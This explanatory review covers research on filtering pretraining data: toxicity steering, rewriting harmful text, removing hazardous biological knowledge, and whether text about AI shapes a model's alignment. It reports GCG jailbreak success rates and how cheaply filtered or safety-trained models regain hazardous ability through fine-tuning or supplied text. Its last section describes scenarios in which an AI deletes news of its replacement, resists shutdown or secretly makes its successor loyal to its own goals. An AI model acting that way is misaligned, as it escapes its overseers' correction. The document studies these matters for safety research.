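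Three features in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5 if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If two of them are only 20 degrees apart and the third lies along a line at 80 degrees to each of their lines, the third has an entanglement of 0.17 and the other two have 0.94. Rearranging features can thus make one easier to adjust separately but others harder. With N features in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, at least one feature must have an entanglement of √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)) or more.

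To see how entanglement depends on the data, Li and colleagues trained a tiny model with four-dimensional activations on artificial sequences. Three generators each produced four distinct patterns, so there were 12 features in four dimensions. The researchers varied how rare one generator's sequences were and trained the model ten times on each dataset. That generator's patterns were highly entangled when they were rarest. As their share of the data grew, their entanglement fell towards that of the other patterns, about 0.8. The theoretical minimum is 0.43, so even common features remained far from neatly separated.

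### Probes and steering

Li and colleagues then looked for a similar effect in the language models. Each OLMo-1B model has 384 attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They ran 8,960 ToxiGen statements through a model and recorded each head's activations at the last token. For each head, they fitted a probe, a simple classifier used to separate toxic from harmless statements with a single flat boundary. They held back a fifth of the statements to test the probes.

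On average, probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The model with 4chan text also had more heads with very accurate probes, and these heads matter most for steering because it uses only the best ones.

To steer a model, Li and colleagues chose the 30 heads with the most accurate probes. As the model generated text, they shifted the activations of those heads away from the toxic side, at one of three strengths. They also tried prompting the model for respectful and unbiased text, as well as supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning on general-purpose datasets. They measured toxicity on 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, using Perspective scores from 0 to 100.

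The results for the clean model and the model with 10% 4chan text are below. "RTP" stands for RealToxicityPrompts. Loss is measured on ordinary web text, so a rise shows damage to the model's general ability.

| Method | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RTP | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RTP | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
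| Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without any intervention, the model trained with 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the clean model, as Longpre and colleagues would have predicted. But the clean model was still far from harmless, since it also produced toxic text, at least when prompts invited it.

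The same steering strength can damage one model more than the other, so it is fairer to compare the two models at similar loss. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 4chan model give almost the same loss, 2.88 and 2.85. Both figures represent real damage, since a loss of 2.60 is roughly equivalent to guessing among 13 equally likely tokens at each step, and a loss of 2.88 to guessing among 18. At these settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

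Weak steering gives a more practical comparison, since it barely affects the loss. With it, the 4chan model did better on both tests, by 20 points on ToxiGen and about 5 on RealToxicityPrompts.

Steering may look more effective on ToxiGen because Li and colleagues used the same dataset to build the probes, choose the heads and directions, and measure the result. They do not say whether they used separate statements for measurement. Both models had this advantage, so it cannot by itself explain why one did better, but it may explain why the gap is so much wider on ToxiGen than on RealToxicityPrompts.

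Preference tuning provides stronger evidence because it does not use the probes and developers routinely apply it to real assistants. After preference tuning, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean one by 11 points on ToxiGen and 17 on RealToxicityPrompts, at nearly the same loss. Supervised fine-tuning produced gaps of only about 2 points. The entanglement account does not explain why the two kinds of post-training differ so much.

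Li and colleagues also tried to break the models with GCG, an automated search for strings of tokens that make a model comply when added to a harmful request. Without steering, GCG succeeded on about four in five of 200 requests with either model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. This difference is weak evidence because it amounts to 15 requests, which could be chance, and because strong steering had damaged the 4chan model's writing much more. A model may fail to give harmful answers simply because it writes less coherently.

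### The argument and its weak points

The case for keeping some toxic text can be set out in five steps:

1. Post-training does not erase a model's ability to write toxic text but only keeps the model from using it.
2. A model represents a concept in a more entangled way when the concept is rare in its training text.
3. Filtering makes toxicity rare, so a filtered model has an entangled representation of it.
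4. With a less entangled representation, post-training can suppress toxicity further and do less damage to other abilities.
5. A model trained with some toxic text will therefore be less toxic after post-training than a model trained on clean text.

Good evidence supports the claim that post-training hides toxicity without erasing it. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced the prompts, found that further training on selected text made models less toxic when they wrote freely, though prompts could still draw out toxic text. But if the ability to produce toxic text remains, that also counts against adding such text to the training data, because the 4chan model would have more of this ability. Anyone who can download the weights can run that model without steering, and it then scores 49.5 on ToxiGen, compared with 41.4 for the clean model. Li and colleagues did not test whether later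 fine-tuning would bring the toxicity back.

The link between rarity and entanglement comes from the artificial sequences, whose patterns were unrelated to each other. Toxicity is different because its elements also occur in non-toxic text. Slurs appear in history books, anger in novels and threats in court reports, so a model can learn much about toxicity from a corpus with few toxic documents.

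In the language models, where nobody knows how many features there are, Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of probes instead of entanglement. The two are related, but a probe can accurately separate toxic from harmless statements even if its direction lies close to that of another concept. Adding 4chan text raised average accuracy by only about one point, even though it made up 25% of the training data, far more than the share they went on to recommend.

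The claim that a less entangled representation reduces side effects does not fit the table well. Medium steering raised the loss by 0.12 in the clean model and 0.23 in the 4chan model, and strong steering raised it by 0.28 and 0.61 respectively. If toxicity were less entangled in the 4chan model, the same steering should have raised the loss less there, unless the same setting moves its activations further. Recognition of toxic text also kept improving up to the highest dose of 4chan data, whereas toxicity under steering was lowest at 10% and then rose again, so better recognition cannot be the only thing that makes a model easier to steer.

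These objections concern the explanation. The conclusion could be right for some other reason, but it has problems of its own.

*The use of 4chan.* Posts on 4chan differ from C4 pages in length, vocabulary, subject and tone as well as toxicity. The experiment has no comparison model trained on the same amount of polite forum discussion, so some of the benefit might come from adding conversation of any kind. Toxicity may also be unusually easy to suppress when nearly all of it comes from one forum with its own style, because post-training can steer the model away from that style. Abuse on the wider web is scattered among novels, news comments and personal blogs, so adding toxic documents from ordinary websites would be a more realistic test.

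Li and colleagues picked a 10% dose of toxic text because it gave the lowest toxicity under steering, and then reported the results on the same tests. Choosing the best of several noisy results exaggerates the benefit. The direction of the effect is more secure than its size, since steered models at every dose were less toxic on ToxiGen than the steered clean model. The best dose is less certain, because ToxiGen toxicity was slightly lower at 15% than at 10% after both kinds of fine-tuning.

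Perspective scored every continuation for toxicity. It tends to miss implied hatred, which many ToxiGen statements contain, and to score text too high when it names a minority group. A steered model could therefore lower its score by not mentioning the group, or by replacing open insults with insinuation. Human ratings of a few hundred continuations would show whether either had happened, but Li and colleagues do not report any.

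A larger model has more dimensions, so it may have room for a clear representation of toxicity even when toxic text is rare. A larger corpus might also contain enough toxic text without any being added deliberately. The 10% dose in this experiment was about 2 billion tokens. If a thousandth of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix were toxic, it would contain nearly 6 billion toxic tokens. The share and the absolute amount of toxic text rose together in the experiment, so its results can't show which of them matters.

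Some evidence also suggests that filtering need not impair recognition. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining, as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and found that the models could still identify medical text almost as well as unfiltered ones. They argue that toxic text is harder to recognize after filtering, because medical text is unfamiliar to a model trained without it, while the words in a toxic sentence also appear in other contexts.

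### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

Developers can also rewrite harmful text and keep its subject matter. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), for example, describes using a language model to remove the abuse from 4chan posts while trying to preserve any useful information.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared deleting harmful text with rewriting it, using models of 1.7 billion parameters. They rated web documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models on different selections. After the same safety training, all the models refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on the GSM8K word problems, because even fine-tuning unrelated to safety often weakens it, and differences appeared. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models complied with after this fine-tuning.

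| Pretraining text | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents rated 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of documents rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on documents rated 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons based on harmful documents | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags used during writing | about 8% |

The rewritten versions explain the subject and its dangers. One turns a web page about postcards of lynchings into a conversation in which a parent explains them to a child. The refusals are dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and says why. The warning tag is a special token that Maini and colleagues scattered through harmful passages during pretraining. When the model writes, a search procedure considers several continuations at each step and discards the half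 most likely to lead to the tag. When the researchers introduced the tag only in fine-tuning, the model complied with about 30% of the requests.

Only the comparison between unfiltered text and documents rated 0 tests deletion by itself, and in that comparison deletion made the model slightly less safe. The larger gains came from text that Maini and colleagues added. They did not report a model trained on unfiltered text plus the refusals and moral lessons, so it is unclear whether those additions would have been enough without rewriting the harmful documents. Unlike Li and colleagues' test, theirs measures whether a model helps with harmful requests, which a model can do without writing anything Perspective would score as toxic.

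*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, varied when the rewritten text and refusals were added to pretraining. Models trained only on safe documents until this material was added, which happened at the start, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe documents was the least safe. Adding the material after 20% or 60% of the tokens gave the safest base models. The study used the same architecture and data as *Safety Pretraining*, so it is not an independent replication. It also included no model trained on unfiltered text, so it supports adding safety material but provides little evidence on whether deletion does harm.

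An outside group, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), proposed in *Beyond Safe Data* that clean data may not be enough because a model can infer harmful facts from harmless ones. They invented facts about drugs and their effects, treating statements about what a drug does as harmless and statements about which drug would cause a given injury as harmful. A small model trained without the harmful statements still gave harmful answers in 30.6% of attacks that supplied the first word of its reply. It had learned that a drug causes an injury and could reverse that fact to name a drug when asked about the injury. Removing every mention of injuries brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

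Li, Tang and colleagues also compared the released model from *Safety Pretraining* with a model of their own, trained on web text with a short safety verdict after every passage. Both refused almost all direct harmful requests, as did a third model with ordinary pretraining and safety training. The model trained with verdicts was the most resistant to attacks. Like the warning tags, the verdicts teach a model to label harmful text as it reads.

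Research on image generators is more favourable to filtering. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that models produced more unsafe images as the share of unsafe training images rose, and that filtering caused no consistent loss of quality. Models trained on no unsafe images still produced some unsafe output. Fine-tuning on only safe images then raised the rate of unsafe output in every condition, so filtering had not protected the models against later training.

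Safety text may offer some of that protection even if it is added late in training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) added safety text to the last stretch of pretraining and found that the models lost less of their safety after preference tuning. A single pass through 219 million tokens gave most of the benefit of repeating the same text to reach 500 million tokens. Having the added text also let the team check it for overlap with the tests. It shared 196 of 1,000 prompts with BeaverTails, one of the three sets of harmful requests, and 185 were exact matches. The team excluded the overlapping prompts from its main results.

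## Hazardous knowledge: whether a model can be kept ignorant

Growing a dangerous pathogen takes precise technical knowledge that only a small share of documents contain. If a developer removes those documents before pretraining, the model may never acquire that knowledge. By contrast, filtering out toxic text does not reliably make a model safer, and one reason may be that a model needs no special knowledge to write an insult.

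### Ignorance and refusal

A model is ignorant of a subject if its weights do not contain the knowledge. It refuses if it has the knowledge but withholds it. Suppose someone asks two models how to open a certain make of safe. The first was trained on the locksmith's manual and learned in post-training to decline such requests. The second was never trained on the manual or on anything that repeats its contents. Neither model helps, and if the second has also learned to decline such requests, their answers may be identical.

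The difference matters once anyone can download the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company running its model as an online service can screen requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a faulty version, but gives up these controls when it releases the weights. In 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the model flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people download more than 3 million times a month. Users can also train an open-weight model to stop refusing, and they have already produced thousands of models with disabled safeguards this way. After such training, the first model in the example would explain how to open the safe, but the second would still lack the information to do so.

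Developers cannot permanently keep hazardous knowledge out of a public model, because users can train it further. Researchers therefore measure tamper resistance, which is how much further training it takes to add that knowledge.

### Proxy knowledge and WMDP-Bio

An exam on making biological weapons would be hazardous to publish, so researchers test proxy knowledge instead, meaning harmless expert knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind. The usual test is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Experts wrote its roughly 1,200 multiple-choice questions about biological processes and laboratory techniques that a person would need to understand before attempting anything dangerous. The benchmark comes with 24,453 documents, mostly scientific papers, on the same subjects.

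Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. A model can beat that without knowing any biology if, for example, the right option tends to be the longest. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), the main study of filtering hazardous knowledge, used two versions of the test to limit such shortcuts. One keeps only questions that are hard to answer with shortcuts. The other is a cloze test, in which the model does not see the list of options, and its choice is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

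A score near chance is good evidence that a model lacks the proxy knowledge. The exam is a weaker measure of real danger, because it may leave out hazardous facts that the model has learned, and a model that passes may still be of no use in a laboratory. Using a proxy lets researchers publish their filters, data and results in full, so other groups can check them.

### A word list and a classifier

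In a controlled experiment, O'Brien and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text with documents containing the proxy knowledge removed.

Their filter starts with a list of about 6,000 terms that a language model extracted from the WMDP papers and that are rare outside this kind of biology. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the corpus. This text search alone was enough to keep 91.58% of the pretraining documents, and it takes little compute even for the 400 million documents in the corpus.

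Documents with two or more of the terms can then go to a classifier, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. The classifier estimates how likely each document is to contain the proxy knowledge, and the program deletes those that score above a threshold. This second step keeps harmless pages that use technical words, such as a public-health leaflet that names several pathogens. The classifier took about 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 graphics processors.

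The team built two filters from these parts. The strong filter skips the classifier and deletes every document that the word list flags, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The weak filter treats pretraining documents the same way but uses the classifier in midtraining, where it deleted 4.96% of the documents. The classifier cleared almost half of the flagged midtraining documents, so the strong filter probably discards a lot of harmless biology.

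The team trained every model on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. The models trained on filtered data saw a little of their text twice to reach the same total. Most of the text came from DCLM, a public collection of web pages. The team did no post-training.

Both filters lowered scores on WMDP-Bio. The unfiltered model answered about half of the standard questions correctly, while the filtered models scored close to chance on the cloze version. The filtered models also did worse on multiple-choice questions, though by a smaller margin. O'Brien and colleagues report no overall loss on four tests of unrelated knowledge and language ability. However, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the strong filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam, and that the team considers the weak filter better.

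Anthropic, whose training data is closed, obtained a similar but smaller effect in the same month. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained new models on the rest. Accuracy above chance on a test of harmful abilities fell by 33%. On a test where guessing gives 25%, that would lower a score of 40% to 35%. The models kept their useful abilities. Outsiders cannot examine what the classifier removed or missed, so they cannot tell why some of the harmful ability remained.

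### Teaching a filtered model what it missed

O'Brien and colleagues measured tamper resistance by continuing to train their models on the WMDP papers, the kind of source the exam questions came from. After 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, the filtered models had improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps.

The team also tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it begins processing the forbidden subject. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the cloze test. But the knowledge came back early in further training, even when the training text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. Filtered models gained nothing on WMDP-Bio from the same articles. This is a practical advantage of filtering,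 since people constantly fine-tune open-weight models for harmless purposes and might accidentally undo circuit breaking.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is modest in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such training run would cost about $50 in rented computing, and that someone could reverse the filter for less than $100. Reversing it may cost more than that, because the filtered models had not fully caught up by the end of the run, but a person who can afford 10,000 training steps can probably afford more.

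O'Brien and colleagues expect the training text to be a bigger obstacle than the computing. The WMDP papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and collecting truly hazardous material should take more expertise than collecting a harmless proxy. Maiwald and colleagues likewise caution that their estimate assumes somebody already has a suitable dataset. How good the dataset would have to be is unknown.

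Their own experiment shows that filtering can be undone when the removed data is available. They trained protein language models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without the proteins of viruses. These models learn to fill in missing parts of amino-acid sequences, much as other models learn to predict words. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and had almost no effect on their predictions for other proteins. The gap widened as the models grew. When the team then trained the largest filtered model on the removed sequences, it caught up fully, and the computing cost between $47 and $79.

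Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make relearning harder. They used medicine as a proxy for hazardous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on what remained, they took one step in reverse on some of the removed documents, adjusting the weights to make that text less probable. They then measured how much medical text each model had to train on to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for models of about 1 billion parameters.

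| Method | Medical tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 100,000 | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 150,000 | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 230,000 | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with reverse steps | 2,090,000 | 20.4 |

The reverse steps left the model worse at biology questions, and slightly worse at general ones, than document filtering alone did. They also depart from the original idea, because the model is exposed to the unwanted text and learns to predict it badly.

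Even 2 million tokens is far less than the 305 million that failed to restore the knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' models. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies measured knowledge. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and layout before it has learned much medicine, whereas answering WMDP-Bio questions requires particular facts. A little training could therefore satisfy Glarou and Jaggi's criterion even if the model still knew little medicine. The studies also used models of different sizes and tested different subjects, so the token counts don't show how much training a model needs to acquire a given amount of hazardous knowledge.

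### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. If a report on drought contains one sentence about a disease outbreak, a document filter must keep or remove the whole report. Rathi and Radford instead removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a proxy for hazardous knowledge because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability. After filtering, the models could still recognise medical text.

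They first found examples of medical tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker medical signal, so that all of "insert the catheter" counted, not only "catheter". Running the autoencoder on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to predict the labels and ran that instead.

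Rathi and Radford tried two ways of using the labels. In the first, the model reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. In the second, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never sees the original token.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect as a compute slowdown. This is how many times more compute the filtered model used than an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. The slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for the largest model with placeholders and about 30-fold for document filtering. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

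The 7,000-fold figure is partly a product of the method, which gave this model no practice at predicting medical tokens. A model could have a very high loss on medical text and still have learned some medicine from the surrounding text, so Rathi and Radford also tested the largest models with questions. On two medical exams, the models with token filtering scored about as well as guessing, while their scores in science subjects outside biology and medicine did not drop. Another language model graded their answers to common health questions about ten times lower than the unfiltered model's for correctness and four times lower for relevance and coherence.

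Some of those answers were fluent but wrong. One filtered model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. A model that lacks the knowledge can mislead people who ask in good faith, so a developer would want it to decline such questions as well.

Filtering raises the same problem here as it did with toxicity, where models trained without toxic text were worse at recognising it. Rathi and Radford tested for this by training their 1.8B models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with placeholders refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model with document filtering learned the rule badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

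Rathi and Radford think their filtered models can recognise medical text because it is unfamiliar to them. That unfamiliarity would be enough for a model to learn when to refuse, but it would not help the model tell one missing subject from another, and the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could probably teach such a model to refuse questions about a whole field, but not to refuse one part of the field and discuss another.

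Token filtering also depends on the quality of the labels. Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random and found that even a small rise in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by setting the classifier to remove more text. This raises recall, the share of unwanted text that the filter removes, but lowers precision, the share of removed text that was unwanted. A large enough model then learns most of the wanted material from what is left. A developer with a poor classifier can therefore still produce an ignorant model, but has to train a larger one and accept somewhat lower performance on everything.

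Token filtering made less difference to tamper resistance than to the slowdown. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing token filtering took roughly nine times as much medical text as undoing document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison at about 1 billion parameters with their own settings and found that it took only 2.2 times as much.

### Whether missing text means missing ability

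These experiments support only the conclusion that filtering can keep small models from learning a field and slows later attempts to teach it to them. People often go further and conclude that a model trained on no hazardous text has no hazardous ability. That inference takes several steps, and some are much better supported than others.

Filtering assumes that the filter finds the hazardous text, but models can learn from scraps that a document filter would let through. Radford and others trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on English web pages, some of which contained the odd French phrase, and the model learned some basic French. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* lets through any document with only one listed term, and it would miss a page that describes a technique in everyday words. The filtering evidently still removed enough to bring a 6.9B-parameter model's score close to chance,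 but a larger model may need fewer examples to learn the same thing. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become less effective beyond a certain model size, as very capable models learn from the few passages that slip through. In their own experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters.

A model might also work out hazardous knowledge from general science, without reading any hazardous text. A chemist can predict from first principles that a reaction will give off heat, but has to measure the yield or look it up. No filter can remove facts that can be derived this way unless it also removes the chemistry they follow from, along with much of what makes the model useful. For facts that have to be measured, a model that has never read the results would have to guess them or help someone repeat the experiments.

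The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did not reconstruct the knowledge missing from their training data, or they would have scored better on WMDP-Bio. But that exam mostly tests recall, and these were base models with no training in step-by-step reasoning, so they were unlikely to reconstruct the knowledge even where it was possible. A small model in the invented-drug experiment described earlier did recover harmful facts from harmless ones, though it only had to reverse a statement it had already learned. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge in practice from filtered data. A direct test would train a strong reasoning model on filtered text that keeps its general science, then give it problems whose solutions appear nowhere in the corpus.

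O'Brien and colleagues showed that a model can help with something it does not know if the prompt supplies the information. They had another language model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of the WMDP papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summaries, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one. Filtering had removed the facts but not the models' ability to read about biology and apply what they read. Many current systems search the web before they answer, so a user may not have to supply the text.

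Circuit breaking helped with this problem. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking tended to fail questions even when the supplied text contained the answer. But further training removes circuit breaking, and none of the team's models withstood a combination of further training and supplied text.

EleutherAI sees a way for developers of closed models to use this weakness. A company could train a model without the hazardous knowledge and connect the model to a restricted library only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. The public would get the same model without the library. The scheme relies on the company's control over access, which it loses when it publishes the weights.

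The argument also works only for abilities that depend on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, whose training text had been filtered for harmful content in general, and found that they did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered models. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts that occur in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which a model can pick up from almost any text. Casper and colleagues find the same broad pattern across the published studies, though removing a narrow topic within a scientific field does not seem to produce lasting ignorance the way removing the whole field does. This may be because a model can fill a small gap from the material around it.

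Hacking is an especially hard case because repairing a security flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it. In describing GRAM, an experimental alternative to filtering, Anthropic cautions that some abilities with both good and bad uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

### Filtering in released models

Several developers say they filter hazardous text out of their training data, but few publish enough for anyone to judge the effect. OpenAI wrote in the documentation for its open-weight gpt-oss models that it had filtered pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and others, who studied gpt-oss in 2025, found the filtering they examined ineffective. Casper and colleagues cannot say why it failed when the filtering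 in *Deep Ignorance* succeeded, because developers rarely disclose how much text they removed or how much computing they used to do it. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies "are incredibly secretive" about pretraining because of competition and worries about copyright.

Developers of biological models have been more specific. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, leaves out the viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the open version of the protein model ESM3 leaves out a large set of viral proteins.

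The most prominent recent case concerns hacking. On 24 October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company had removed data related to cyberattacks from the model's training because it did not want an open-weight model to advance hacking ability beyond what already existed. The company had published the weights by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

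*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains how Moonshot reached that decision. The company had noticed that the model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws during post-training, although nobody had tried to teach it hacking. It traced this to security-related text in the midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, and removed both. On an internal test of writing working exploits, the released model solved 81.0% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security data.

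The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still succeeds at most of these tasks and does better than its predecessor, Kimi K3. The remaining ability may come from earlier training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, and Maier does not mention that security text was removed from pretraining. The ability may also come from general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. Outsiders cannot test either explanation because Kimi's training data is private.

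The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a guide for developers, recommends combining filtering with other safeguards. It calls filtering one of the most durable defences available for open weights, but notes that a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone supplies, and that researchers have not established which training text leads to which abilities.

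Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, has become more critical of filtering. In late 2026 he wrote that the paper may have been too optimistic and should have tried harder to show how the defence fails. He still thinks that filtering prevents a model from learning the removed material, but considers it insufficient when the weights are public, because people can train the model on that material or put it in the prompt. He worries that companies treat filtering as a complete solution, and he described Moonshot's results as weak.

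In 2025, O'Brien reasoned that a model would add little for a person who could find hazardous papers for it to read, because that person could simply read them. He gave up that argument after a year in which AI agents had come to run much of his own research, not because of a new measurement of the filter. If a model can plan and carry out technical work, it may add a great deal even for someone who already has the papers. He wants developers of open-weight models to invest in methods that would also stop a model from learning hazardous material later or reasoning about it when a user supplies it, which no published method does reliably.

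## Text about AI and safety: whether it shapes how a model behaves

Filtering training data can keep a small model from learning precise facts, but safety also depends on a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when it has several options. Suppose two models manage a company's email, and each reads a message saying that the company will replace it on Friday. Both can delete the message before anyone else sees it, but only one does. They have the same knowledge but different dispositions. Filtering out the knowledge of how to delete messages would not solve this problem, because an email assistant needs it.

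Researchers call a model aligned if it tends to act as its developers and users intend, and misaligned if it tends to work against them, for instance by deceiving them, seeking power or resisting shutdown. Developers mostly rely on post-training to align models. Several recent experiments test whether text used earlier in training, especially text about AI, already makes a model more or less aligned.

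### The alignment prior

A base model continues a text in the manner of whoever seems to be writing it, so it continues a pirate's diary in the style of a pirate. If the prompt says that the writer is an AI assistant, the model has to predict what an AI assistant would do based only on its training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment prior as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when it acts as a particular persona. For the persona of an AI assistant, this is the model's tendency towards aligned or misaligned behaviour at the start of post-training.

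Much of what people write about AI, in science fiction, news reports and safety research, describes it going wrong. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that a model trained to predict such text may adopt the bad goals it describes. This hypothesis, called self-fulfilling misalignment, assumes that training on statements about AI can lead a model to behave as they describe. For example, a model trained on many articles saying that AI systems hide their mistakes might hide its own, even if its training data included no conversations in which an AI did so. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner as calling the idea still "pretty hypothetical".

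### Four models and 4,174 dilemmas

Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled pretraining experiment on this hypothesis. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The baseline was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* with new midtraining. For the second model, they filtered out text about AI. The third and fourth were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI, which made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages. One model's documents showed AI behaving badly, and the other's showed it behaving well.

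The filter used a word list to remove any document that mentioned terms such as OpenAI, large language models or HAL 9000, or that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills" or "dangerous". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and the team filled the gap by repeating some of the remaining text. The filter therefore removed almost all discussion of AI, favourable or not, along with some unrelated pages.

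To measure dispositions, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The misaligned option always offers some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. Each model answered every question in four wordings and with the options in both orders, so guessing would produce 50% misaligned choices.

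Claude based 2,671 of the questions on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety. For each of these, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and chooses well, and about as many in which it chooses badly. The documents included news reports, research papers and film summaries, and explained why the AI rejected the other option. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents. The table shows how often the base models made misaligned choices.

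| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

Adding aligned documents had by far the largest effect, and it was as strong on the questions without matching documents. Adding them to filtered text lowered the first figure further, to 4%, but the filter made little difference after post-training.

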